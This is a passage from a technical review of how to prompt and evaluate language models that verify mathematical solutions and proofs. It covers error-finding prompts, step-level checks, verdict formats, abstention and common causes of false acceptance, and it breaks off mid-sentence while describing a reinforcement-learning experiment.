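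Earlier conversation can also shift a model's threshold for accepting a solution. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had three models judge mathematics solutions that people had marked as fully correct. In some tests, the conversation began with an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this lowered the false rejection rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The researchers detected no gain in the models' ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

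On one of the three models, an instruction to be lenient lowered false rejections by only about 1.8 points, which could be chance. An instruction about strictness may therefore have less effect than expected, and less than an unplanned feature of the conversation. Judging each solution in a fresh conversation avoids that unplanned effect.

### Searching for prompts that find the right error

A rejection alone does not show that the verifier found the error. Naik and colleagues noticed that GIMO made most models reject nearly every wrong proof, but they couldn't tell whether the models had found the mistakes or were just rejecting most proofs. They therefore looked for prompts that would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the actual error.

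The researchers took 200 olympiad proofs, 140 of them wrong. Experts had graded the proofs but had not marked the errors, so GPT-5 Mini, given a correct proof and a marking scheme, described the error in each wrong proof. The researchers checked 15 of these descriptions. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, then repeatedly revised a set of prompts. The goal was that, for each wrong proof, at least one prompt would expose the error. The prompts had to be general rather than written for particular proofs.

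A rejection counted as a success only if the verifier rejected the proof for the right reason. A second call to GPT-OSS-120B compared the verifier's criticism with GPT-5 Mini's description of the error. Without this check, a prompt that made the verifier reject everything would have received a perfect score.

The search produced 12 prompts that together exposed 137 of the 140 errors. With the same prompts, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B also detected errors in 137 proofs, and Qwen3.5-35B detected errors in 90. About 85 percent of the errors these two models detected matched the descriptions.

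This is good evidence that GPT-OSS-120B can recognise most of these errors with the right guidance. It does not show that the model would do as well on new proofs, because Claude Code tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs and one success in 12 attempts was enough. The verifier model also judged whether the criticisms matched the error descriptions, and people had checked only about a tenth of those descriptions.

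Extreme Skeptic, the strictest of the 12 prompts, exposed only 108 of the 140 errors. Naik and colleagues do not explain why, but the prompt's wording may be the reason. It sets a very high standard without giving the verifier a way to find the mistake. A verifier can satisfy the prompt by objecting to a routine step the proof omits, but that rejection does not count because it misses the real error.

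Other prompts in the set give the verifier a specific task, such as looking for a simple counterexample to every lemma, or identifying the premises of each conclusion and checking that the conclusion follows. In one example, the verifier accepted an invalid combination of inequalities with the minimal prompt but caught the error with the prem
ise prompt. The verifier finds different errors with such prompts. Its verdicts with the lemma prompt differed from those with a strict general prompt on 51 percent of the problems.

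The 12 prompts were still too strict to use alone, since some rejected up to 37.3 percent of correct proofs. The researchers ran a second search and combined the verdicts of the resulting prompts in a 12-call vote, which a later section covers. They also merged the instructions into one long prompt, but it did about as well as the basic prompt. Adding every useful check to a single prompt is therefore unlikely to work.

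### Judging each step separately

A verifier can judge each step of a proof in a separate call instead of going through all the steps in one response. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B divide proofs into steps, judge each one and accept the proof only if every step passed, a rule Guo and colleagues also use. On the 429 proofs from Ma and colleagues' dataset, precision rose from 73.6 to 89.4 percent, but recall fell from 78.5 to 36.4 percent. These figures and the reported accuracies imply that the false acceptance rate fell from about 8 percent to 1 percent.

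Recall falls because a correct proof has to pass many tests. If the verifier accepts each correct step with probability a, and its verdicts are independent, it accepts a correct proof of n steps with probability:

t = aⁿ

If a verifier accepts each correct step with probability 0.95 and rejects a proof when it rejects any step, it would accept a correct 20-step proof only 36% of the time, assuming its verdicts are independent. Real verdicts are not independent, but a verifier that is right about almost every step can still reject most long, correct proofs.

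One remedy is to confirm each suspected flaw before counting it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a system that does this on 21 proofs. The system rejected all 10 invalid proofs, accepted eight of the 11 valid ones and reached the same verdicts in three runs. The other three valid proofs relied on unstated conventions. This is a much better balance than Mahdavi and colleagues found, though with only 11 valid proofs in the test, the true acceptance rate for valid proofs could be anywhere from about 40 to 94 percent.

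*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* gives stronger evidence for proposing errors and confirming them in separate calls. In its system, one call proposes errors in the whole solution or a part of it. Another call receives the full solution and a single proposed error, and judges whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial. The verifier rejects the solution if it confirms a substantial error.

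The researchers measured both tasks by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific errors.

The 0.90 measures only the second stage, which can't catch an error that hasn't already been proposed. The full system also did better than repeated votes on whole solutions. With both methods limited to rejecting at most 5 percent of correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, the full system rejected 70 percent of wrong solutions and repeated voting rejected 38 percent. Because the limit was the same, the full system was better at telling wrong solutions from correct ones rather than simply stricter.

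*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares the two stages to the work of a human referee, who first suspects a step and then checks whether it is wrong. It also cites evidence that models that fail to find an error can often correct it once they are given its location.

### A prompt to start from

The prompt below combines these ideas for a verifier that has no reference solution. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so it is a starting point.

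> Decide whether the solution below fully answers the problem.
>
> 1. Write down exactly what the problem asks for and what the solution shows. Note anything missing.
> 2. Read to the end before objecting to any step.
> 3. Quote the steps most likely to be wrong.
> 4. Test each one. Redo the calculation, check the conditions of any theorem, or look for a counterexample among small and extreme cases.
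> 5. If part of the argument is missing, write it out. The gap is minor only if two or three routine lines fill it.
> 6. Reject the solution if you confirm a fault that undermines its conclusion and is more than a minor gap or slip, or if you cannot settle whether a step the conclusion depends on is correct.
> 7. If the problem asks for a proof of a false statement, accept a solution that shows the statement is false. Reject one that claims to prove it.
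> 8. Ignore style, length and choice of method. Do not excuse a serious fault because the final answer is right.
>
> End with ACCEPT or REJECT.

Clause 1 catches solutions that prove something other than what the problem asked, or only part of it. For example, if the problem is to solve x² = 2x, it should catch a solution that checks x = 2 and stops without finding x = 0. Clause 2 is there because a verifier that reads line by line may miss how the proof fits together.

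Clauses 3 and 4 make suspecting an error and confirming it separate steps. Using a separate call for each would probably work better, since the studies tested separate calls, but it would cost more. Quoting the step keeps the verifier to what the solution contains. Searching for a counterexample would expose the false step from "divisible by 4 and 6" to "divisible by 24", because the counterexample 12 is easy to find.

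Clause 5 borrows from the repair prompt. The verifier will probably fill gaps anyway, so it has to write down what it adds. For the step from 2 and 3 to 6, the missing line is that 2 and 3 have no common factor. That is routine, so the gap is minor, but a gap that needs a new lemma is serious. *LemmaBench* (2026) found that model judges tend to reject proofs for imprecisions that would not matter to people, so the clause sets a rough limit on gaps instead of forbidding them.

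Clause 6 sets the threshold. Its last sentence specifies what happens when the verifier remains unsure, so changing that sentence is the easiest way to make the prompt stricter or more lenient without affecting how the verifier searches.

Clause 7 covers problems that contain a mistake. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a task to prove an "if and only if" statement that was false in one direction. Some solvers pointed this out, and model judges took marks off for it. On another false statement, model judges rewarded invented proofs that human graders gave zero.

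Clause 8 guards against irrelevant objections and against trusting the answer too much. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3-8B judged a result correct but rejected the step because it used a decimal approximation.

Clause 5 should match the labels in the test set, allowing fewer gaps if only a perfect proof counts as correct.

After a trial, the verifier's explanations usually suggest what to change. If it accepts too many wrong solutions:

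| What went wrong | What to change |
|---|---|
| It never questioned the faulty step | Add a specific test to clause 4, such as checking the direction of each implication |
| It found the fault but called it minor | Narrow the definition in clause 5 and give an example |
| It filled a large gap without counting it | Have it list every argument it adds before giving a verdict |
| It reported a serious fault but still accepted | Put the rejection rule from clause 6 just before the verdict |

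If it rejects too many correct ones:

| What went wrong | What to change |
|---|---|
| It objected to a routine step that the solution left out | Say who the intended reader is and which results need no proof |
| It used a different definition or convention | Have it check whether the two versions are equivalent before objecting |
| It reported an error that was not there | Require a calculation or counterexample that demonstrates the error |
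| It remained unsure about a correct step | Change clause 6 so that only a confirmed fault leads to rejection |

The first two problems in the second table correspond to the two kinds of false rejection in *AdvancedMathBench*. One verifier rejected a valid argument about stability because the argument used a standard approximation without deriving it. Another verifier rejected a valid proof because the proof built a family of sets from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same family.

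It is best to change one clause at a time and test the new prompt on solutions that weren't used to write it. If t and f both fall, the verifier has mostly become stricter. If f falls and t stays about the same, it has become better at finding errors. A prompt that works for one model should be tested again before it is used with another, because GIMO greatly improved Qwen's judgement of proofs but made GPT-OSS-120B's worse on the same set.

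## Specifying the form of the verdict

A verifier's prompt also sets the form of the reply. The reply can be a single word or a full analysis, and the verdict can be a label, a grade or a probability. The prompt can also let the verifier decline to judge. Some of these choices affect how well the verifier judges, while others only affect how much of its judgement a program or a person can use.

### Reasoning first or answering at once

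A language model writes its reply one token at a time, so a verdict at the start can't benefit from reasoning that comes later. Lu and colleagues had all their models reason first, citing earlier work that found this more stable than multiple-choice verdicts.

*SLMJury* compared the two orders in small models. Thirteen judges gave a one-word verdict within 10 tokens and, separately, a verdict after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Each judge made 64,824 judgements in each form, on mathematics, science and general reasoning. Here is the accuracy of five of them:

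| Judge | One word | Reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The one-word verdicts were more accurate for eight of the 13 judges on mathematics, while the reasoned verdicts were more accurate for eight of the 13 on general reasoning. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, rose from 71.4 to 94.6 percent when it could reason.

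The mathematics result is weak evidence for skipping the reasoning on hard problems. Every judge saw the reference answer, and the one-word prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, so it only had to compare two answers. The reasoned prompt let the judge reject a solution because of its working, which counted as an error when the final answer was right, since the labels were based only on final answers. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on long proofs without reference material.

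Once a model reasons, more reasoning may add little. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges scored 96.5 percent on an accuracy-classification task at their default reasoning effort and 96.4 percent at low effort. On the ambiguous cases, they scored 64.2 percent at default effort and 64.5 percent at low effort.

Asking a judge to write its own criteria before comparing answers may help more than asking it to reason at greater length. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models compare pairs of answers to general questions, then swapped the order and checked whether the preference held. Writing criteria first cut inconsistent preferences by 16.1 percent, while deeper reasoning brought only a minor improvement. This test doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge can prefer the wrong answer in both orders.

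### Reading the verdict from the first token

Before writing a token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write. Some evaluation software saves time by comparing the probabilities of the two verdict words only at the first position of the reply and recording the more likely one. Software that forbids every token except the verdict words has the same effect.

But the model may not have been about to give a verdict. Suppose the two verdicts are X and Y, and the probability that the model's first word is X is 1.2 percent, Y 0.8 percent, and some other word 98 percent. The software records X, although the model would almost certainly have started on an analysis that might have ended in Y.

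Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often five open models of up to 8 billion parameters would begin their answers with a verdict. Each model was told to choose the better of two responses and answer in exactly one character, and it saw every pair in both orders. Depending on the model, the labels and the questions, it would have begun with a verdict in both orders on 51 to 100 percent of pairs.

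On 924 pairs, the model would not have done so. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the first-token verdict on 89.7 percent of these pairs, compared with 47.5 percent for verdicts taken from the written replies. In 827 of the 829 first-token reversals, the verdict favored whichever response came first.

Accuracy changed much less, by under one point in seven of ten conditions and by 6.7 points at most. The models were close to guessing on the affected pairs, whichever way the researchers read the verdict. The method therefore mainly distorts measurements of a judge's bias towards the first response.

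The study concerns choices between two responses, and nearly all the affected pairs came from Qwen3 models. A verifier that accepts or rejects a single solution has no response order to swap, but a forced reading could still favour one of the two verdict words regardless of the solution. The study did not test this.

A model may open with one verdict and then reason its way to the other, which happened on up to 5.5 percent of the pairs where the verdict came first. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge opens with a verdict, which can be measured without labeled data. This rate needs to be measured again for every prompt, since changing the option labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised it from 51 to 68 percent for Qwen3-8B.

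### Naming an error and stating an answer

Requiring a verifier to quote the first error lets a reader check its objection. If it rejects the earlier solution to 3 − 2(x − 4) = 5 and quotes the line 3 − 2x − 8 = 5, the reader can confirm the error with one substitution. A program can also check that the quoted line appears in the solution, which catches objections to steps the solver never wrote.

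No controlled test isolates this requirement for binary verdicts. The nearest is a two-pass grader that Ma and colleagues tried on olympiad proofs. In the first pass, the model decided whether the proof was correct and identified its main errors. In the second, it used those notes to give a grade from 0 to 7. The table shows the average distance from the experts' grades, in points:

| Grader | One pass | Errors first, then grade |
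|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 |

The extra pass helped the two weaker graders slightly and made the strongest one worse. Having the model grade the proof, criticise its own grading and then give a final grade also changed little.

A judge can name a serious error in a solution and still accept it. In *QEDBENCH*, judges critiqued university-level proofs before or after grading them, and often identified substantial flaws in proofs they passed or graded too generously. Strict pass-or-fail prompts did not remove this leniency. One remedy is to have the judge only label each error as minor or substantial, and let a program apply the rejection rule. This still fails if the judge labels a fatal error as minor.

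A prompt can also ask the verifier to state its own final answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier's own wrong answer can mislead it, but nobody seems to have tested whether requiring or forbidding a stated answer helps. Stating the answer does make contradictions visible. If the verifier accepts a solution but gives a different answer, the verdict needs rechecking. If it rejects a solution but agrees with the answer, its objection must be to the reasoning.

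### What a binary label discards

An ACCEPT verdict covers both a solution in which the verifier found no fault and one that barely passed. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) models each pass-or-fail verdict as a hidden score compared with a cut-off. If every score's distance from the cut-off grows or shrinks by the same factor, all the verdicts stay the same, so they don't reveal the overall scale of those distances.

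Suppose two judges accept any solution they privately score above 5 and reject the rest. One scores two solutions 6 and 4, and the other scores them 8 and 2. The second judge's scores are much further apart, but both judges accept the first solution and reject the second. Adding a middle grade for scores between 3 and 7 would reveal this difference, because the first judge would give both solutions the middle grade, while the second judge would give one the top grade and the other the bottom grade.

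Cole constructed 14 such changes of scale from a judge's assessments of answers to mathematics and science questions. All 14 could be detected when the judge used three grades, but none could with two. His statistical model roughly fit the data for those questions but failed on a set of medical questions. He is mainly concerned with judges that supply training rewards, and recommends asking them whether each criterion is fully met, partially met or not met.

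Finer grades are only useful if the grader can tell them apart. In *RefGrader* (2025), models had to find all the errors in a proof and then grade it from 0 to 7. They tended to overrate proofs that deserved between 0 and 4, but they separated these well from the better ones. Their grades would have looked good if reduced to correct or incorrect, so such a grader may be fit for accepting and rejecting proofs even if its partial credit is unreliable.

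The choice of scale also affects how well models agree with human raters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement was highest on a scale from 0 to 5. That result combines general judging tasks, some of them subjective, so it may not apply to proofs.

### Grades from 0 to 7

Ma and colleagues argue that labeling proofs only as correct or incorrect is too coarse for choosing the best of several. If a judge marks five of 16 proofs correct, its labels don't rank those five. In their test on 29 problems, human experts gave the proofs chosen by a binary judge an average of 2.48 points out of 7. The proofs chosen by their best 0–7 grader averaged 4.14, close to the 4.62 that always choosing the best proof would have earned.

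Those averages overstate the benefit of the scale, because the 0–7 grader also had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and its score was the median of five runs. Ma and colleagues report that their other 0–7 graders also beat the binary ones, but the 0–7 grader did significantly worse without a marking scheme.

Mahdavi and colleagues compared binary and 0–7 prompts on the same 29 problems and on 60 others, using GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. The 0–7 prompt was not consistently better for choosing correct proofs, but the proofs chosen with it had higher grades on average.

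Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. The first is how success was measured. On 15 of the 29 problems, none of the candidate proofs was correct. Choosing a proof worth 4 points over one worth 1 on such a problem raises the average grade, but the chosen proof is still wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that the 0–7 prompt worked better for finding the best incorrect proof.

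Mahdavi and colleagues also judged every proof 32 times and averaged the results, so a proof accepted 29 times ranks above one accepted 20 times. Averaging turns binary verdicts into a fine scale, which a single binary verdict can't provide. With only 29 problems, one different choice moves the result by more than 3 percentage points, so small differences between the prompts mean little.

A verifier that must accept or reject each solution still needs a cut-off to turn a grade into a verdict. Grades are more useful for ranking candidates, or for finding nearly complete proofs that someone could repair.

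A plain question can work surprisingly well. Lemmata's blog post *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader* describes a trial with nine olympiad proofs, three good and six bad, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and presented as complete. Asked in a fresh session whether each proof was "largely complete" or had "significant gaps", the same model caught four of the six bad proofs and accepted all three good ones. When o3-mini-high judged its own proofs this way, it caught one of six bad ones.

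The sample is tiny, and the blogger was the only grader. Catching four of six bad proofs is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 30 to 90 percent. The wording of the labels also sets a lenient standard. In one of the two bad proofs that passed, the model identified the gap but classified it as not critical.

### Using the probability of every score

When a model writes a score, software normally keeps only the score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, also use the probabilities of the scores that the model could have written in its place. If p(v) is the probability of score v, the result is the expected score:

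expected score = sum over all v of v × p(v)

Take two candidate solutions on a scale from 1 to 5, with these invented probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 5 | 4.50 |
| Candidate B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 5 | 3.95 |

The most likely score is 5 for both, so an ordinary judge would usually report a tie. But A has the higher expected score, because the model gave B a substantial chance of deserving a low score. In the full method, Kwok and colleagues also average over several criteria and repeated runs.

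They illustrate the effect with two attempts by a coding agent to speed up a database query. Only one attempt had properly tested that its new query gave the same results as the old one. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the attempts 100 times:

| Method | Right attempt ahead | Tie | Wrong attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

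Not all of the improvement from 12 to 69 comes from better judgement, because tossing a coin to break the 88 ties would have put the right attempt ahead about 56 times. The expected score also put the wrong attempt ahead 31 times, which the ordinary judge never did.

On a larger set of coding tasks, using 20 levels raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1 to 77.5 percent. Kwok and colleagues also tested the method on robotics and medical tasks. In mathematics, they used it only as an extra training reward for a small model, which needed about 10 percent fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. They did not test it on accepting or rejecting proofs.

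Unlike the first-token method, this one lets the model write an analysis first, then reads the probabilities at the point where it writes its score. It needs access to those probabilities, which many providers of frontier models withhold. The paper describes a two-stage workaround for such models.

A simpler approach is to read the probability that the model answers "true" to a single yes-or-no question. In the robotics tests, a method based on this often gave a probability of 1.0 almost immediately, so it could not distinguish real progress from an attempt that later failed. A verifier can also include a confidence score in its reply, but that score is just generated text. Neither score should be treated as the chance that a solution is correct until someone has compared it with known results.

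### Letting the verifier abstain

A verdict limited to TRUE or FALSE doesn't distinguish a confirmed error from a step the verifier couldn't settle. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), a study of medical questions, adds UNKNOWN as a third option. It examines whether models abstain selectively on difficult cases, since abstaining at random would only reduce the number of solutions judged.

Agrawal and colleagues show how much this can depend on the rest of the prompt. They had gpt-oss-120b choose among conflicting answers to a problem, with the option of choosing none. When it had to follow a strict checking procedure, it abstained on many problems for which one of the answers was right:

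| Problems | Right answer available | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71 | 8 (11%) |
| MATH-500 | 121 | 51 (42%) |
| JEEBench | 138 | 109 (79%) |

One of the 51 was an unreadable reply rather than an abstention. When the model could judge freely, it also abstained often on JEEBench, in 68.4 percent of cases where the answers conflicted. These abstentions were nearly always the best available choice, because a right answer was available in only 6.1 percent of them. When the model did choose an answer, it was right 98.1 percent of the time.

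This was a test of choosing among answers. Nobody appears to have compared verdicts on single proofs with and without the option to abstain. The option is only useful if the system handles an abstention differently from an acceptance or a rejection, for example by running a second check. If the system treats every abstention as a rejection, a verifier that abstains when unsure only becomes stricter.

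### What the candidate must state

For problems with a definite answer, the solver's prompt can also make the verifier's task clearer by requiring a final answer in a marked place. A program can then reject any solution without one before the verifier sees it.

There seems to be no controlled test of how requiring a boxed final answer affects verification, but the requirement can change the reported results. Lu and colleagues, for example, discarded solutions that had no boxed answer. Suppose a solver makes 100 attempts, of which 60 are right, 20 are wrong and 20 have no final answer. Its accuracy is 60 percent if the missing answers count as wrong and 75 percent if they are discarded. If 80 percent of the solutions a verifier accepts are correct, it improves accuracy by 20 points in the first case and 5 in the second. The 15-point difference comes from discarding attempts with no final answer,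 which doesn't require a language model.

A proof may have no final answer to mark, but the solver can state whether the proof is complete. Lemmata asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to end with the words "A complete proof was not found" if it failed. The model did so on three of 12 problems, correctly each time. The six bad proofs in the trial all lacked this admission, so its absence was weak evidence that a proof was correct.

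### Replies that a program cannot read

Some replies contain no usable verdict, often because the verifier reaches its length limit while still reasoning. Lu and colleagues discard these replies. Zhou and colleagues count each one as half an acceptance, as if the verifier had guessed at random. *SLMJury* labels them "Undefined" and counts them as errors.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a verifier judges 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions:

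| | Accepted | Rejected | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong solutions | 9 | 81 | 10 |

If the unreadable replies are discarded, the verifier accepts 72 of 80 correct solutions and 9 of 90 wrong ones. If each counts as half an acceptance, it accepts 82 of 100 correct solutions and 14 of 100 wrong ones. The table adds two other rules:

| Unreadable replies count as | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
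|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (discarded) | 90% | 10% | 90% | 89% |
| Half an acceptance | 82% | 14% | 84% | 85% |
| An error | 72% | 19% | 76.5% | 79% |
| A rejection | 72% | 9% | 81.5% | 89% |

A second verifier that always gives a readable verdict and has a balanced accuracy of 86 percent would look worse than this one if unreadable replies were discarded, and better under each of the other rules.

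Discarding unreadable replies also hides the correct solutions lost to them. Precision is the same as when unreadable replies count as rejections, because the same solutions are accepted, but the share of correct solutions accepted looks 18 points higher. If the verifier runs out of tokens mostly on hard problems, discarding those replies makes the test easier than the real task.

A test should handle missing verdicts the way the system will in practice, whether by counting them as rejections or by asking again. Villuri and colleagues gave their judges up to 500 tokens, then retried unreadable replies with up to 1,500. The retry produced a verdict 95 percent of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 54 percent of the time for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which often reached the new limit without a conclusion.

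The program that reads the replies can also cause errors. A search for "correct" will also match "incorrect" and phrases such as "the first step is correct". Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by asking the model to end its reply with a box containing only the verdict. The labels ACCEPT and REJECT are also safer than "correct" and "incorrect", because neither contains the other.

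## How wrong solutions come to be accepted

A verifier can accept wrong solutions even when it is much stronger than the solver. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 wrong proofs by GPT-OSS, and it accepted seven, a false acceptance rate of 14.6 percent. The paper reports an accuracy of 87.2 percent, but 41 correct verdicts out of 48 is 85.4 percent. Despite the high accuracy, precision was zero because every proof GPT-5 accepted was wrong. At this rate, someone who kept sampling proofs from a solver that cannot solve the problem would get one accepted after about seven attempts on average.

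Taking the majority of five verdicts did not solve the problem. If GPT-5 had accepted each of the 48 wrong proofs at random 14.6 percent of the time, the majority would have accepted only about one of them. So GPT-5 probably misjudged some proofs repeatedly rather than making random mistakes.

### One of the accepted proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues print one of the seven. The problem is to find every positive integer k for which the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n,0), C(n,1), ..., C(n,n) is divisible by n + 1, for every positive integer n. The answer is all even k. The proof correctly rules out odd k. For even k, it counts two kinds of object:

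- Tables of zeros and ones with n rows and k columns, where every column has the same number of ones. The number of such tables equals the sum in the problem.
- Polygons with n + 1 numbered corners, where one corner has a star and the others hold the rows of such a table.

Rotating a polygon moves its star, so the polygons fall into groups of n + 1, and their total is a multiple of n + 1. The next step in the proof is a claimed one-to-one match between polygons and tables, which would make the number of tables a multiple of n + 1 too.

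The tables and polygons do not match one to one. Reading the rows off a polygon, starting after the star, does not record which corner had the star, so each table comes from n + 1 different polygons. With n = 1 and k = 2, for example, there are two tables and four polygons. The number of polygons would be a multiple of n + 1 however many tables there were, so the argument proves nothing about even k.

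GPT-5 wrote in its summary that the solution had a "clean combinatorial construction", that "the bijection and counting are clear" (a bijection is a one-to-one match), and that the conclusion agreed with the known answer. The summary mentioned no test of the claimed bijection, which fails in the smallest possible case.

### Repeating the faulty step

In the example from Naik and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B accepted the invalid combination of inequalities by repeating the proof's reasoning word for word and declaring it valid. Naik and colleagues found this behaviour in every model whose false acceptances they read.

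The GIMO prompt includes a warning to verifiers about one such fallacy, concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. The step resembles adding two inequalities, which is valid, but subtracting them can fail. For example, 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, but 5 − 3 = 2 is less than 4 − 1 = 3. A verifier that writes "subtracting the second inequality from the first gives A − C > B − D, as claimed" has copied the step without checking it.

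A verifier may accept a wrong solution because it restates the argument without checking it. This is usually easy to recognise in the verifier's written reasoning, which paraphrases the solution with an added "indeed" or "as claimed" but contains no new calculation, example or condition. The risk is greatest with the coherent errors that strong solvers make.

Naik and colleagues caught the error with a prompt that tells the verifier to identify the premises of each conclusion. The prompt also lists mistakes to watch for, such as reversed implications, sign errors and uses of "without loss of generality" where the omitted cases matter. Separating the premises from the conclusion makes it harder for the verifier to approve a step by merely restating it.

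Testing small cases would have exposed the error in the polygon proof, but a narrowly worded instruction could miss the statement that needs testing. The prompt that looks for a counterexample to every lemma covers only statements labelled "Lemma", "Claim" or "Fact". The polygon proof states its one-to-one match under an ordinary heading, so a verifier following the prompt literally could skip it. In tests, this prompt rejected very few correct proofs but missed many errors. It would be safer to ask for a small test of every statement that the conclusion depends on, whatever the solution calls it.

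It might also help to give the verifier only the premises of a suspect step and ask what follows from them, so that it has no conclusion to copy, though this remedy is untested.

### Filling a gap for the candidate

In Naik and colleagues' other example, the verifier invented a missing justification and accepted the proof as if the solver had supplied it.

*LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, includes a puzzle in which a solution has to derive "Controlled" from two statements it has already established, "Operational" and "Dispensers". Under Rule 5, these two together imply "Controlled". One model's solution cites both statements and the rule. Another model's solution cites only the two statements, which do not imply "Controlled" without the rule. A formal checker rejected that step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves.

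Many teachers would forgive this omission, since the missing rule was part of the puzzle. Filling gaps is a normal part of reading mathematics, and a verifier that never filled them would reject almost every proof. But filling a gap can lead a verifier to accept a wrong solution when what it adds is false or is what the solver had to prove.

A verifier may have accepted a wrong solution if its analysis gives a reason that is missing from the solution. Such a reason often follows a phrase like "this holds because" or "the author presumably means". One can check by searching the solution for each reason the verifier gives.

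The repair prompt makes the verifier state what it adds to a solution. Naik and colleagues' Strict Grader prompt tries to prevent these additions by describing the verifier as someone who "pretends not to know much math" and forbidding it to fill gaps. This may make the verifier fill fewer gaps but also object to routine steps.

### Accepting a plan without its key step

A verifier can also accept an incomplete proof without supplying anything, simply because the method is a good one. Suppose the problem is to prove that if you choose n + 1 different numbers from 1 to 2n, one of them divides another. Here is an invented candidate solution:

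> Sort the numbers from 1 to 2n into n groups so that, of any two numbers in the same group, one divides the other. We chose n + 1 numbers, so two of them are in the same group. Therefore one divides the other.

This is the standard method, and every sentence is true, but the solution omits the hard part, which is defining the groups and explaining why they exist. The missing step is to group two numbers together if dividing each by 2 as often as possible leaves the same odd number. For n = 3, the groups are {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6} and {5}. A verifier may recognise the method, write that the solution "correctly applies the pigeonhole principle", and accept it without noticing the gap.

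An audit in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* suggests that false acceptances often involve solutions that omit an important step. GPT-OSS-120B checked solutions to competition problems in two stages, first comparing the final answer with the known one and then judging whether the written argument was complete. The researchers compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of GPT-5.4 and examined the 17 disagreements by hand. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in 13 of them, rejecting three correct solutions and accepting ten that omitted an important step. In most of the ten, the solver's technique could plausibly have led to a correct proof.

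The researchers examined only disagreements, so they would have missed any incomplete solution that both models accepted, and ten is therefore a minimum for the sample. The check also required a matching answer, which removed many other kinds of wrong solution before the second stage and made omissions a larger share of the wrong solutions that remained.

Flawed proofs of research-level problems may be especially likely to pass in this way. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes fluent proofs whose faults are concentrated in a few unjustified claims on which the rest depends. A verifier that spreads its attention evenly over such a proof will find most of it sound. In an audit of eight proofs, a small sample, the paper attributes every failure to "premise smuggling", one of its four categories.

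When a verifier makes this mistake, its analysis usually names the method and describes the outline, but does not quote the line that should prove the difficult step. The remedy is to make the verifier look for that line. One prompt by Naik and colleagues has it state what the problem requires, state what the proof proves, and list the differences. Another has it check whether a proof that something exists "actually constructed and verified" an example. For the candidate above, this check leads directly to the missing groups.

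A marking scheme can also help, because it lists the steps that must be present, but a known answer helps less. In the audit's comparison with GPT-5.4, before the researchers resolved the disagreements, agreement was 88 percent when judging completeness alone and 91.5 percent when the answer comparison was added. The ten incomplete solutions had passed both stages.

### Judging by the look of a proof

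Wrong proofs by language models often look professional, with headings, numbered equations and a confident conclusion. If a verifier has learned that good proofs tend to look like this, it may accept a bad one because of its appearance.

Surface features of a problem and its proof can predict whether the proof is labelled correct in a test set. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small neural network on a numerical summary of each problem and proof in the Open Proof Corpus. It judged 75.3 percent of the test proofs correctly, compared with 70.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. They then wrote a rule that ignores the argument. It predicts "incorrect" if the problem contains the word "triangle", "correct" if the text contains three hyphens in a row, and "incorrect" otherwise. The rule was right 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at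 geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate their sections with hyphens.

This shows that a verifier could score well on that test without understanding proofs, but not that GPT-4.1 or any other verifier relies on such cues. For evidence on that, Mahdavi and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on proofs from the same corpus, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the human label. They then tested it on the same competition proofs and final-answer solutions that they had used to compare prompts:

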